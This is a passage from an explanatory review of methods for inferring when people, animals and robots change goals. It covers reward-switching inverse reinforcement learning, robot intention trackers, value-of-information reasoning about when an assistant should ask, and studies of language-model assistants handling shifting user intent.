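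That advantage may be partly an artefact, because at each step PRISM's network receives the mouse's current action as well as its location before it weights the intentions. If one intention in the corridor were always to step left and another always to step right, a network given the current step could pick the matching intention every time and appear to predict the agent perfectly.

### Too many explanations

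The two imaginary intentions are an example of a more general problem. A model with enough reward functions and switches can fit almost any path, including one that has nothing to do with goals.

Rewards are ambiguous even when they never change. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, so even perfect knowledge of how an agent acts does not reveal what it wants. When rewards can change at every step, the problem gets worse. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from a formula for all the rewards that fit a given pattern of behaviour:

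r_t(s, a) = log P_t(a | s) + v_t(s) − δ E[v_{t+1}(s′)].

Here P_t(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s at time t, δ is the discount on future rewards, and E is the average over possible next states s′. Any function v that is zero at the end gives a sequence of rewards that explains the behaviour perfectly. If v is zero throughout, the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability. On this account, the agent in the corridor turned round because it found turning round rewarding at that moment.

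Shehab and colleagues narrow the possible explanations by looking for one with the fewest switches. Their algorithm starts at the end of the path and works backwards. It extends the last stretch as far as a single reward function can explain, then begins a new stretch, and repeats this until it reaches the start. They prove that no other explanation has fewer switches.

The method needs to know the agent's action probabilities, which an observer has to estimate from many paths. In a 5-by-5 grid with 50 time steps and five true switches, it needed a huge number of them:

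| Paths observed | Switches found, on average |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

With too little data, the method misses real switches rather than detecting false ones. It also assumes that switches occur at the same times in every path. By contrast, the observer in the corridor can detect a switch from two steps on a single path, but only because someone has already specified the goals, the costs and the agent's reliability.

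The models of mice need only a few hundred paths because they restrict the possible solutions in other ways, such as allowing only a handful of intentions. DIRL also makes the weights change slowly, and PRISM penalizes rapid changes in the maze, though not in its other two tests. These penalties have the same effect as a low γ. Without some preference for persistence, models tend to infer extra intentions and switch rapidly between them. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a weakness of earlier methods that inferred the number of intentions from the data.

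Choosing the number of intentions remains partly a matter of judgment. The HIQL analysis used two for the thirsty mice, based on a score that penalizes extra parameters, while SWIRL and PRISM used three. The data differed somewhat, since Ke and colleagues analysed paths of 500 steps and describe the earlier ones as only about 20 steps long. When they allowed a fourth intention, it mostly split "explore" in two. PRISM's fit to held-out mouse paths kept improving up to six intentions, the most tested, and its fit to the robot videos showed no sign of levelling off. The researchers chose four for the robot because the stretches of behaviour became too short to name with more. Zhu and colleagues regard such choices as an advantage because researchers can decide how finely to divide behaviour, but this also means that a count of an animal's goal switches depends on how many goals the researcher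 allowed.

A stronger check is whether the inferred rewards still predict behaviour when the surroundings change. Cao and colleagues prove that, for agents that choose by a softmax rule, observing behaviour under the same rewards in sufficiently different environments can determine those rewards up to a constant. The commuter's new starting points helped in a similar way, by ruling out alternative stops. Shehab and colleagues tried a version of this test with a second method, which assumes that all the rewards are mixtures of a few basic patterns. They learned rewards in an open grid and used them to predict an agent's paths after adding barriers. The log-likelihood was −1.252, almost equal to the −1.250 for the true rewards, compared with −1.355 for DIRL and −1.324 for a single unchanging reward. For this test they gave the method the agent's exact action probabilities, which an observer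 of a real person or mouse would not have.

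## Robots that track a partner's changing goal

A robot that helps a person reach for a cup has to detect a change in the person's goal while the person is still moving, whereas someone studying mice can wait until a recording ends to work out when the animal changed its goal. The robot's own movements also affect what the person does next.

Designers have found three ways for a robot to handle a partner's change of goal. The robot can keep a probability for each possible goal and update it after every action. It can assume the person has one goal until their actions no longer fit it, then conclude that the goal has changed. Or it can use a neural network trained to recognize changes of goal.

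### Letting the probabilities shift

*Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2018) describes a tracker for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. It uses the forward recursion with a switch probability of 0.1. Its evidence for each object is how close the arm is to it and how well the person's command agrees with the command that would take the arm there. The tracker multiplies the two as if they were independent, but a command towards an object also brings the arm closer to it, so the result is probably overconfident.

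The robot blends its own command with the person's, and the robot's share of the blend depends on the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals. The robot gives no help when the gap is 0.3 or less, because help towards the wrong goal could be worse than none. Its share reaches a maximum of 70% when the gap exceeds 0.9. The table shows the robot's share under this rule for the probabilities that the forward recursion gave in the corridor.

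| Step | Direction | Probability of A | Gap | Robot's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | towards A | 0.80 | 0.60 | some, towards A |
| 2 | towards A | 0.92 | 0.84 | some, towards A |
| 3 | towards A | 0.95 | 0.91 | maximum, towards A |
| 4 | towards B | 0.61 | 0.22 | none |
| 5 | towards B | 0.26 | 0.47 | some, towards B |

The robot lets go after the first step back, when A is still the more likely goal. The real tracker reacts more slowly because it averages its observations over two seconds to smooth out jerks and corrections, so just after a switch the average still includes commands meant for the old goal.

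*Hierarchical Intention Tracking for Robust Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Assembly Tasks* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that tracks a person's intentions at two levels. The person lines up four pairs of electrical connectors in any order, and the robot pushes each pair together. Cameras follow the person's wrist, and a filter estimates which pair the person is working on. Moving to the next pair doesn't change the final goal, so this filter mostly tracks subgoals. It keeps some probability on pairs the person has already aligned, because the person may return to them after a failed push.

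Another filter estimates whether the person wants to work undisturbed or to take hold of the robot and guide it after a failed push. A wrist moving towards the connectors suggests that the person wants to work undisturbed, and a wrist moving towards the robot's hand suggests that they want to guide it. Huang and colleagues expect people to change this kind of intention less often, so they recommend a lower switch probability for it.

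The robot also waits before acting on either estimate. It registers that the person is aligning a pair of parts only when the probability of that pair has stayed above 80% for 1.5 seconds, and it moves to push the parts together only after that probability has fallen below 25%. It lets the person guide it once the probability that they want to do so has stayed above 90% for half a second. Because of these delays, a brief reach towards the wrong part has no effect, but the robot is also slower to respond to real changes of goal.

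### Learning the partner's reliability

How strongly a turn suggests a switch depends on how reliable the agent is, and a robot may not know this in advance. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* describes a filter that estimates the determinism β together with the goal. For each possible goal g, it keeps a probability distribution over β and averages over it to judge each new step:

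P(step | g) = ∫ P(step | g, β) p(β | g) dβ.

Each step then updates both the probability of the goal and the distribution over β.

Estimates of β can be badly wrong if the observer doesn't allow for switches. Suppose the observer in the corridor starts out thinking the agent is equally likely to be reliable, stepping towards its goal 95% of the time, or erratic, doing so 60% of the time. The agent takes three steps towards A and then two towards B. An observer with γ at 0.1 still finds the two possibilities about equally likely (51% for reliable). An observer who assumes a fixed goal is 96% sure that the agent is erratic, because only noise can then explain the turn.

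A simulation shows the same problem on a larger scale. In 500 runs, a target moved around a grid with 45 possible goals and picked a new one every 30 to 100 steps. The target's reliability changed at the same time, although the filter assumes it is constant. The last column shows how often the method's most probable location for the target was correct, averaged over forecasts of the next 20 steps.

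| Method | Average probability given to the true goal | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal, fixed β | 0.17 | 33% |
| Fixed goal, learned β | 0.16 | 34% |
| Switching goal, fixed β | 0.31 | 55% |
| Switching goal, learned β | 0.34 | 61% |

Most of the improvement comes from allowing switches. Learning β helps a little when the filter allows switches and hardly at all otherwise. Learning β also makes the estimates steadier. In one run, the target's β was 2 but the method with a fixed β assumed 8, so it gave each step too much weight as evidence and its estimates swung between goals. The full method takes less than two milliseconds per step, which is fast enough to follow a moving robot.

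### Declaring a switch when nothing fits

When a person changes goals, a robot helping them needs to know which of the work already done is still useful, and it can't get this from a probability for each goal. Someone who gives up on a smoothie and makes a parfait still needs the fruit but not the blender. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this problem. A person and a robot take turns preparing a meal, and neither can repeat an action. The robot has a "policy bank", a large collection of action sequences that produce each recipe.

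Take a small kitchen with three recipes:

| Action | Smoothie | Parfait | Porridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch fruit | yes | yes | yes |
| Fetch yogurt | yes | yes | no |
| Switch on blender | yes | no | no |
| Fetch granola | no | yes | no |
| Boil water | no | no | yes |

The robot follows the person's actions like this:

1. Keep up to three candidate subsets of the person's past actions. Each subset is a guess about which actions serve the current goal.
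2. When the person acts, add the new action to every subset.
3. Check each subset against the policy bank. It passes if a known way of making one recipe includes all of its actions, in any order.
4. If at least one subset passes, carry on. If none does, declare a switch.
5. After a switch, look for earlier actions that still count. Rank them by "generality", which is how commonly they appear across recipes, and drop the least general first. Keep up to three subsets that fit a single recipe together with the newest action.

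Suppose the person fetches fruit and switches on the blender. Both actions fit a smoothie. The person then fetches granola, and no recipe includes all three actions, so the robot concludes that the person has changed goals. It discards the blender action first because that action belongs to only one recipe, while fetching fruit belongs to three. The remaining actions fit the parfait, so the robot continues with that as the goal.

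The ranking saves time because the number of subsets doubles with every action, reaching 16,384 after 14 actions. By starting with long subsets of general actions, the robot will probably soon find one that fits, though it may never reach the right one.

A separate classifier assigns each recipe a probability based on a set of actions. Ghose and colleagues trained it on 300,000 sequences from their policy bank, and it identified the right recipe for 86.8% of the sequences held back for testing.

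### Robot actions that make people's actions informative

A robot can also learn a person's goal faster by choosing its own actions well. In the small kitchen, suppose the person has fetched fruit, which fits all three recipes, and it is the robot's turn. Fetching yogurt helps with two recipes, while each of the other actions helps with only one. If the robot fetches the yogurt, each useful action left for the person fits only one recipe, so whichever one the person takes will reveal the goal. If the robot switches on the blender instead, the person may fetch the yogurt, which leaves both the smoothie and the parfait possible.

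The robot therefore prefers actions that serve many of the goals that are still possible. These actions are likely to be useful, and taking them leaves the person with what Ghose and colleagues call "differentiating actions", which serve only a few goals. The robot chooses an action by looking three turns ahead and considering the five most likely actions at each turn. After a switch, it repeats this search for every candidate subset and combines the results. Each choice takes two to five seconds, which may be acceptable when cooking in turns but would be too slow for controlling a robot arm.

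Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, give a general measure of how informative a situation is. For every pair of goals, they compare the actions that a person would probably take under each, then add up the differences:

M(s) = Σ D(actions under goal i, actions under goal j),

where D is a measure of distance between two probability distributions. In the corridor, an agent that wants A steps left, say, with probability 0.8, and one that wants B does so with probability 0.2. One common choice of D gives a distance of 0.6. In a side passage that leads into the corridor, both agents would walk the same way and the distance would be zero. Situations with a high M are "critical decision points", and the robot tries to steer the person towards them.

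In a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, robots that did this inferred goals earlier and more accurately than those using other methods. However, the method assumes that people never switch goals during a task. A person who changes their mind after the last decision point may do nothing to reveal it.

### Thirty recipes and three simulated cooks

The 2025 cooking study used 30 recipes for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits. With 30 recipes to begin with and 29 to switch to, there were 870 pairs, and the researchers ran each of them three times. A meal took 28.7 steps on average if nobody made a mistake. The simulated cooks were of three kinds:

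- One kept the same goal throughout.
- Another switched once, at random, and always acted correctly for its current goal.
- The third also switched once, but had a 10% chance of a mistake at every step.

The main competing method was a version of Jain and Argall's tracker. The other two chose actions that would reveal the cook's goal, but assumed that the goal never changed. One used critical decision points, and the other chose the action that would most reduce the robot's uncertainty.

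When the goal stayed fixed, the new method and the tracker both made their last wrong guess about halfway through the meal, earlier than the other two. When the cook switched goals, the new method found the new goal sooner than the tracker, with or without mistakes. It also guessed correctly more often and wasted fewer steps.

These results do not show that checking for consistency is better than filtering, because the new method also steers the cook towards informative actions, while the tracker only watches. Either difference could explain the advantage. Ghose and colleagues describe their version of the tracker as judging each recipe by the latest action and the previous probabilities. A full inverse planning model would also use the state of the kitchen. If the fruit is already on the counter, the parfait has fewer steps left, and the model would account for this without deciding which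 past actions still count.

### Learning what a change of course looks like

In *GUIDER 2.0*, Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to recognise when people operating mobile robots remotely, for example to dismantle nuclear facilities, switch targets. The network uses the last three seconds of the robot's motion, plus a local map when the robot is driving, but has no information about which targets are available. It estimates only whether the operator has changed target within the last half second.

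The training data came from simulations of 100,000 journeys by a mobile base and 75,000 movements by a robot arm. About two thirds included a change of target or approach. At each change, a small language model picked the new target from the simulator's list and gave a reason, such as how close it was. A motion planner then planned the movement. Approaching the same shelf from another side or trying a new grip on the same object was not labeled as a switch.

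| Simulated test | Mobile base | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| Switches | 17,103 | 18,527 |
| Detected within half a second | 96.9% | 99.1% |
| False alarms per minute | 1.57 | 0.15 |

False alarms matter more when operators rarely change their minds. If an operator picks a new destination once every five minutes and the false-alarm rate stays the same, the detector for the base will raise about eight false alarms for every real switch, while the detector for the arm will raise fewer than one. The base's turns are probably harder to interpret because it has to steer round obstacles even when its destination stays the same.

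A false alarm does not immediately change the robot's estimate of the target, because the detector's output first passes through a gate that opens gradually. Let π be the detector's current probability of a switch and θ its alarm threshold. The system adds up evidence ζ, which fades over time:

ζ_new = max(0, ζ_old × e^(−Δt/0.35) + Δt × [log odds of π − log odds of θ]),

where Δt is the time between updates in seconds. An S-shaped function turns ζ into a gate value between 0 and 1. For the arm, θ is 0.55. If the detector jumps to 0.95 and stays there, with an update every 0.05 seconds, the gate is 19% open after one update, 45% after two and 81% after four. A single spike fades before the gate opens far.

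The gate controls how quickly the target scores can change. Normally, an object that the gripper is moving away from can lose at most 0.005 of its score per update, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 takes at least four seconds. If the gate is fully open and the arm's motion no longer supports that object at all, the limit is five times higher and the same fall can take as little as 0.8 seconds. Scores for objects that the arm seems to be approaching also rise faster.

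This resembles a switch probability that rises when something happens, like the γ that jumped when a gate came down in the corridor, but there the extra information came from the surroundings. In GUIDER 2.0, the same movement both opens its gate and changes the scores, so the system partly counts the same evidence twice. The scores are useful for ranking targets, but they are not Bayesian probabilities and need not add up to 1.

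### Careless actions and shared actions

The three approaches respond differently to a slip. Suppose the agent in the corridor takes three steps towards A, one towards B by mistake, and then another towards A. With γ at 0.1, the probability of A falls from 0.95 to 0.61 and then recovers to 0.85. Under Jain and Argall's rule, the robot would stop helping for one step and then resume.

The consistency check can only keep the current goal or declare a switch. Suppose someone making a smoothie has fetched fruit and switched on the blender, then picks up granola by mistake. The robot declares a switch to the parfait, exactly as it would if the person had changed their mind. When the person starts to blend, the granola no longer fits, and the robot has to declare a second false switch to get back to the smoothie.

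The simulated cook with a 10% error rate took about 14 turns per meal, so roughly three quarters of its meals should have included at least one mistake. The new method still beat the tracker on these meals, which suggests it recovers well. But none of the study's four measures counted false switches, so it is unclear how often they happened.

A motion detector can also wrongly register a change of goal if the operator accidentally steers the arm the wrong way for long enough. But the scores provide a second check, because once the arm is moving towards the original object again, its motion supports that object. Even an open gate then barely speeds up the fall in the object's score.

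Actions that serve two goals can delay the detection of a switch. If someone has fetched only fruit and yogurt when they decide to make a parfait instead of a smoothie, the consistency check doesn't detect the change, because both recipes use those ingredients. The delay does little harm as long as the robot also sticks to steps the recipes share. Once the person reaches for the granola, the robot still treats the fruit and yogurt as relevant to the new goal.

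While the person's actions are equally likely under both goals, a filter's probabilities drift towards an even split, so it needs slightly less evidence to favour the new goal once an action distinguishes the two. A motion detector does not help if the old and new targets lie in the same direction. For example, an operator who is reaching for a cup and decides to take the plate behind it may not change the arm's path until it passes the cup.

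### Tests with people

The trajectory predictor's most natural test used recordings of pedestrians. In its other physical tests, experimenters changed the destinations of a drone and a four-legged robot. On five public pedestrian recordings, its forecasts for the next 4.8 seconds were off by 0.34 to 0.46 metres on average. Three neural networks that generate many possible paths had average errors of 0.54 to 1.47 metres, though they often did better when judged on the best of 20 attempts. The predictor also had the advantage of using each pedestrian's whole path so far, whereas such networks usually use only 3.2 seconds of it. The recordings were not labelled with the moments when pedestrians changed their minds, so they tested forecasting but not the detection of switches.

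Jain and Argall recruited 12 people who had never operated a robot arm. In one study, the participants watched the arm repeat 30 movements that an expert had recorded, and predicted its goal. The expert had switched targets partway through eight of the movements. Jain and Argall also compared their tracker with two older methods, one that favoured the nearest object and one that assumed a fixed goal. They report that the tracker inferred people's goals better than either method and responded well when the goal changed.

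The cooking method has had only one physical demonstration. One of the researchers cooked with a robot and switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait. The robot recognised the change when the researcher put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. Jain and Argall's tracker, given the same opening actions and the same switch, recognised the change only at the final step. The researcher named each action aloud so that the robot could identify it, although the method is meant for situations where people can't explain their goals. Ghose and colleagues suggest that cameras could identify the actions instead.

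In the connector study, people chose their own order of work while the robot responded to them. Five people each did ten trials with the full system and ten with each of two simpler ones. With the simpler system that people could not guide by hand, an average of 1.2 of the four pairs were left unassembled. With the full system, people recovered from every failed push and used 5.7 joules of energy per trial, compared with 21.0 with the simpler system that they had to guide all the time. But the simpler systems lacked whole modes of working, so the comparison shows the value of combining the modes rather than of tracking changes in intention. In the one trial for which Huang and colleagues give accuracy figures, the system identified the current pair 90.4% of the time.

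Contreras and colleagues tested GUIDER 2.0 on recordings of 20 people operating a simulated robot. Each person did five tasks, and in some of them the experimenters told the person to change target partway through. When people switched from one cube to another, GUIDER 2.0 settled on the right cube about 0.7 seconds earlier than the old system did. In more than 80 of the 100 trials, it identified the object no sooner than the old system.

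The driving results are harder to attribute to switch detection. The new system recognised the destination 0.54 seconds earlier on average, but the largest gain, 2.38 seconds, came in a task with no change of target. When people had to redirect the base, the gain was only 0.04 seconds, and when they had to redirect both the base and the arm, the new system was 0.17 seconds slower.

In 20 recordings from a real robot arm, the new system identified the right object earlier 13 times and never later. The mean gain was 1.73 seconds but the median was only 0.14, so a few recordings account for most of the improvement. The "switch" in these recordings was the moment the operator finished positioning the arm and began to reach for an object, which is more like the next step of a plan than a change of mind.

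Because these were all recordings, GUIDER 2.0's estimates could not affect what the operators did. In live use, an operator who feels the arm pulling towards the old object may push back harder or stop to see what the arm does. The simulated movements used to train the detector included neither reaction.

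## When an assistant should act on an apparent new goal

Jain and Argall's robot arm stops helping when the difference in probability between the person's two most likely goals falls to 0.3, whatever the person is reaching for. A fixed threshold like this doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. A probability of 0.74 that someone has changed their mind may be enough to justify handing them a different cup, but not cancelling their flight. The assistant has to consider both how likely the new goal is and how bad it would be to act on it wrongly.

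### Following, waiting and asking

Suppose the agent in the corridor is a person and an assistant is helping them. Helping with the wrong goal has a loss of 1, and helping with the right one has a loss of 0. After the fourth step, the first one back towards B, the switching-goal model gives A a probability of 0.61 and B a probability of 0.39. The assistant's expected loss is 0.39 if it keeps helping with A and 0.61 if it switches to helping with B.

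The assistant could also ask the person which goal they have. If they answer truthfully, it makes no mistake, and the only loss is from the question itself, including the interruption. Asking is therefore better than guessing if this loss is less than 0.39. After the fifth step, B has a probability of 0.74, so the best guess is B and the limit falls to 0.26.

The assistant could also wait for one more step and then guess. After the fourth step, the next step has a 0.45 chance of going towards B, which would leave A with a probability of 0.26, and a 0.55 chance of going towards A, which would leave B with a probability of 0.15. The expected loss from guessing then is 0.45 × 0.26 + 0.55 × 0.15 = 0.20, plus the loss from the delay.

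| Option | Expected cost after step 4 | Expected cost after step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep helping with A | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Switch to B | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Wait one step, then guess | 0.20 + delay | 0.20 + delay |
| Ask | cost of the question | cost of the question |

The same belief can therefore justify different responses. After the fourth step, if the penalty is 0.5 for asking a question and 0.3 for a step of delay, the assistant should keep helping with A. If the penalty for delay is only 0.05, it should wait. If the penalty for asking is only 0.1, it should ask.

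A person's answer about their goal also goes out of date. If γ is 0.1, the person has a one in ten chance of having a different goal one step after answering, so an assistant that asks early in a long task may need to ask again.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

The two possible mistakes rarely cost the same. Let F be the cost of a false switch, in which the assistant moves to B while the person still wants A. Let M be the cost of a missed switch, in which it stays with A when the person wants B. Switching has the lower expected cost when P(A) × F is less than P(B) × M, which means when

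P(B) > F / (F + M).

The threshold is 0.5 when a false switch and a missed switch are equally bad. If a false switch is four times as bad as a missed one, perhaps because it means cancelling a booking, the threshold rises to 0.8. If a missed switch is four times as bad as a false one, the threshold falls to 0.2.

| Cost of a false switch | Cost of a missed switch | Best guess after step 4 | Ask if it costs less than | Best guess after step 5 | Ask if it costs less than |
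|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | 0.39 | B | 0.26 |
| 4 | 1 | A | 0.39 | A | 0.74 |
| 1 | 4 | B | 0.61 | B | 0.26 |

In the second row, the extra step towards B makes asking a question more valuable. The person probably wants B by then, so staying with A is likely to be wrong, but switching is still too risky. A sixth step towards B would raise the probability of B to 0.90, which is enough to justify switching even with these penalties.

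### What a question is worth

Decision theorists call the expected benefit of an answer its value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to assistants built on large language models. Let V(b) be the expected value of the best action under the assistant's present belief b, and b_y its belief after hearing answer y. The value of question q is then

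VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The assistant asks the question for which this value exceeds the cost by the most, and acts if no question is worth its cost.

The formula accounts for the stakes, unlike a confidence threshold. In one test, the assistant earned a reward of 1 for correctly guessing an animal and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis, so the same doubt justified more questions about the patient than about the animal. Across four tasks, including flight recommendations and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

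People sometimes misunderstand a question or answer it wrongly. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) proves that asking is better than guessing when the penalty for asking plus the error rate of the answer is below the error rate of the best guess. After the fifth step in the corridor, the penalty must therefore be below 0.16 if one answer in ten is wrong, compared with 0.26 if answers are always right.

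Questions are also less valuable when mistakes are easy to correct. If the person can stop the assistant early, so that a mistake carries a loss of 0.3 instead of 1, guessing B after the fifth step has an expected loss of only 0.08. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include such corrections in their method, REVOIR, which compares the value of asking with the value of acting and then hearing what the user objects to. When simulated users could correct its answers to ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting corrections, than the other methods in the comparison.

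On household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of a simulated user's preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as a model specially trained to ask them, which satisfied 44%. General reasoning models did not balance asking against acting well. They tended to ask fewer questions when given more time to reason, apparently because they used the time to improve their answers.

The drawbacks of asking depend partly on what the assistant does while it waits for a reply. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that keep working during the wait. This reduces the delay, but a question still uses the person's attention, and several tasks may be competing for it. The timing of the question also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites work by Adamczyk and Bailey showing that how well people do a task depends on when someone interrupts them.

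### Hotels in Porto

A user has spent an hour planning a week in Lisbon with a travel assistant, which has reserved a hotel there. The user then writes, "Which hotels in Porto do you recommend?" They may have chosen a new destination, added a side trip, started comparing the two cities, or typed the wrong name.

The assistant can treat this message the way it treats a step in the corridor. Each reading of the message has a prior and a likelihood, the probability that someone in that situation would send this message next. The numbers below are invented.

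| Reading | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Best action on the Lisbon hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side trip | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.44 | Shorten the stay |
| New destination | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.012 | 0.27 | Cancel |
| Comparison | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.009 | 0.20 | Keep |
| Slip | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.09 | Keep |

Suppose a user who has been planning a trip to Lisbon asks about Porto. The message could be a slip, or the user could want a side trip or a new destination. A slip has a high prior because the user probably still wants to visit only Lisbon, but its posterior is low because such a user would hardly ever ask about Porto. A new destination explains the message best but had a low prior. A side trip resembles a subgoal, because the user still wants to go to Lisbon.

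The assistant can recommend hotels in Porto straight away. That helps under three of the readings and does little harm under the fourth. The assistant needs to know which reading is right only if it has to do something about the Lisbon reservation, for example because free cancellation ends tonight.

If every wrong action has a loss of 1, the best guess is to shorten the stay, with an expected loss of 0.56. The table shows how much three possible questions would help, assuming that undecided users say so and that users who made a slip notice it only if the question contrasts the two cities.

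| Question | What the assistant still cannot tell apart | Expected cost after the answer | Ask if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you mean Lisbon?" | Side trip, new destination, comparison | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| "Do you still want to go to Lisbon?" | Side trip, slip | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| "Would Porto be instead of Lisbon, or as well?" | Nothing | 0 | 0.56 |

The last question is the best of the three. Asking "Did you mean Lisbon?" is natural but would rule out only the least likely reading. Asking "What is your budget in Porto?" would give the assistant new information, but not about what to do with the reservation.

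A question can be informative without being useful. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* describes BALI, a cooking assistant that asks a question when the expected information gain outweighs the disruption of interrupting. For example, when someone who wants a quick Italian dinner adds pasta to the pot, the robot asks whether they want red or white sauce. This works well if every uncertainty affects what the robot should fetch. In tests on ambiguous questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that two methods aimed at reducing uncertainty gave answers nearly as good as REVOIR's, but with one of the language models they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

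If free cancellation lasts another week, the assistant can wait. Suppose the user next writes, "How long is the train from Lisbon?" If the probability of that message is 0.30 given a side trip, 0.05 given a comparison, 0.02 given a new destination and 0.001 given a slip, the probability of a side trip rises to 0.90 without the assistant having to ask.

### Messages as evidence

Outside an invented example, the likelihoods have to come from a model of how people choose their words. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023), built one for a simple case. A human and a robot work together to reach one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors, and the human may begin by giving the robot an instruction. An observer then infers the goal from

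P(g | u, actions) ∝ P(g) × P(u | plan for g) × Π P(a_t | plan for g),

where u is the instruction. The new term is the probability of the words given a plan, and the model calculates it in three stages:

1. Work out the team's best plan for each gem.
2. Pick out the robot's actions that are worth mentioning, such as passing a key or unlocking a door.
3. Use a language model to calculate how likely the human's exact words are as a request for those actions.

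The language model was Curie, a small version of GPT-3, prompted with seven examples of actions paired with requests. If the human says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?", a gem they can already reach becomes an unlikely goal, because they wouldn't need the door open to get it. Gems closer to another door also become less likely goals.

The researchers compared the model with 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions. Its correlation with people's judgments was 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 with actions alone. When people had seen the instructions but the model had not, the correlation fell to 0.87. The instructions helped most at the start, before anyone moved, when people who had read them gave the true goal an average probability of 0.51, compared with 0.23 for the others.

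Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, turned the observer into an assistant called CLIPS. It infers the goal from both words and actions, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost:

a* = argmin Σ P(goal, plan | evidence) × (expected cost of reaching the goal after action a).

An assistant may not need to ask which goal a person has if one action would serve all the likely ones. In one puzzle with two red doors, the human asks the robot to unlock a red door without saying which. One of them leads to both the blue and the green gem, so CLIPS opens that door while still unsure which gem the human wants. Similarly, an assistant might recommend hotels in Porto before settling what the user means.

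CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 in the gem puzzles, compared with 0.55 when it used only words and 0.31 when it used only actions. Its choices about how to help had a correlation of 0.96 with those of 100 people. CLIPS doesn't ask questions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave that ability to future work.

CLIPS also updates its beliefs using only the human's actions and words, not its own choices. The human's plan includes actions for the robot, so a robot that counted its own behaviour as evidence might stand still and then conclude that the human must want something that requires no help.

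Both models draw one goal at the start and keep it, so they can favour the old goal even after someone announces a new one. Suppose the person in the corridor takes three steps towards A, then says, "I'm going to B instead", and that these words are 50 times as likely from someone who wants B than from someone who wants A. The fixed-goal model had odds of 64 to 1 on A before the announcement, so it still gives A a probability of 0.56. With γ at 0.1, the switching-goal model gives B a probability of 0.89. Adding the switching rule to CLIPS looks straightforward, but the published experiments do not test it.

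### Language models and changing goals

Later systems use language models for more of the inference. *AutoToM* uses one to propose possible goals and beliefs and to estimate the probabilities that connect them to actions. Using GPT-4o, it answered an average of 81% of questions correctly across five tests of reasoning about other minds, compared with 63% when GPT-4o answered directly. None of those tests was designed to measure how well a system detects a goal switch.

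AutoToM's method of saving computation could also cause problems after a turn. It starts with the latest moment and adds earlier ones only if its answer is too uncertain. In the corridor, the fourth step alone gives B a probability of 0.8. That is certain enough to meet the threshold in the paper's worked example, so AutoToM would stop and answer B without considering the three steps towards A, even though the full switching-goal model still favours A at that point.

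Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, explicitly allow goals to change. Their method, GOOD, revises its list of possible goals as a person talks. In one version, a language model compares the candidates in pairs, and GOOD ranks them by how often they win. With simulated users, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that did not explicitly track goals in shopping, household and coding tasks. But each simulated user had a fixed profile that the assistant gradually uncovered, so the experiments did not test how GOOD handles a user who abandons one goal for another.

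*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) separates three ways a user's request can change. A user looking for a restaurant in New York may add that they are vegan, which reveals more of the same intent. They may change New York to Brooklyn, which replaces one detail. Or they may move from finding a restaurant to booking a table, which changes the task. The assistant has to keep whatever still applies. For example, a user who changes a trip from Lisbon to Porto may have the same dates and budget.

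Researchers have tested ordinary language-model assistants on such changes. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) contains 315 banking, retail and airline tasks with planned goal shifts, and measures how well an assistant recovers after each shift. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), Zhang, Cao and colleagues rewrote tasks as conversations in which the user revises or withdraws earlier requests. As the amount of outdated information grew, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384. Telling the models exactly what the user finally wanted improved their scores, but not to the level they reached when given the task in a single message. Estimating the goal better would therefore solve only part of the problem, because old requests can still distort the assistant's work.

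Assistants can also respond to a change that the user mentions and then rejects. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* that the mention alone can make a model fail the original task. In the travel example, a user might ask about Porto, decide against it and later find Porto's train times in their Lisbon itinerary.

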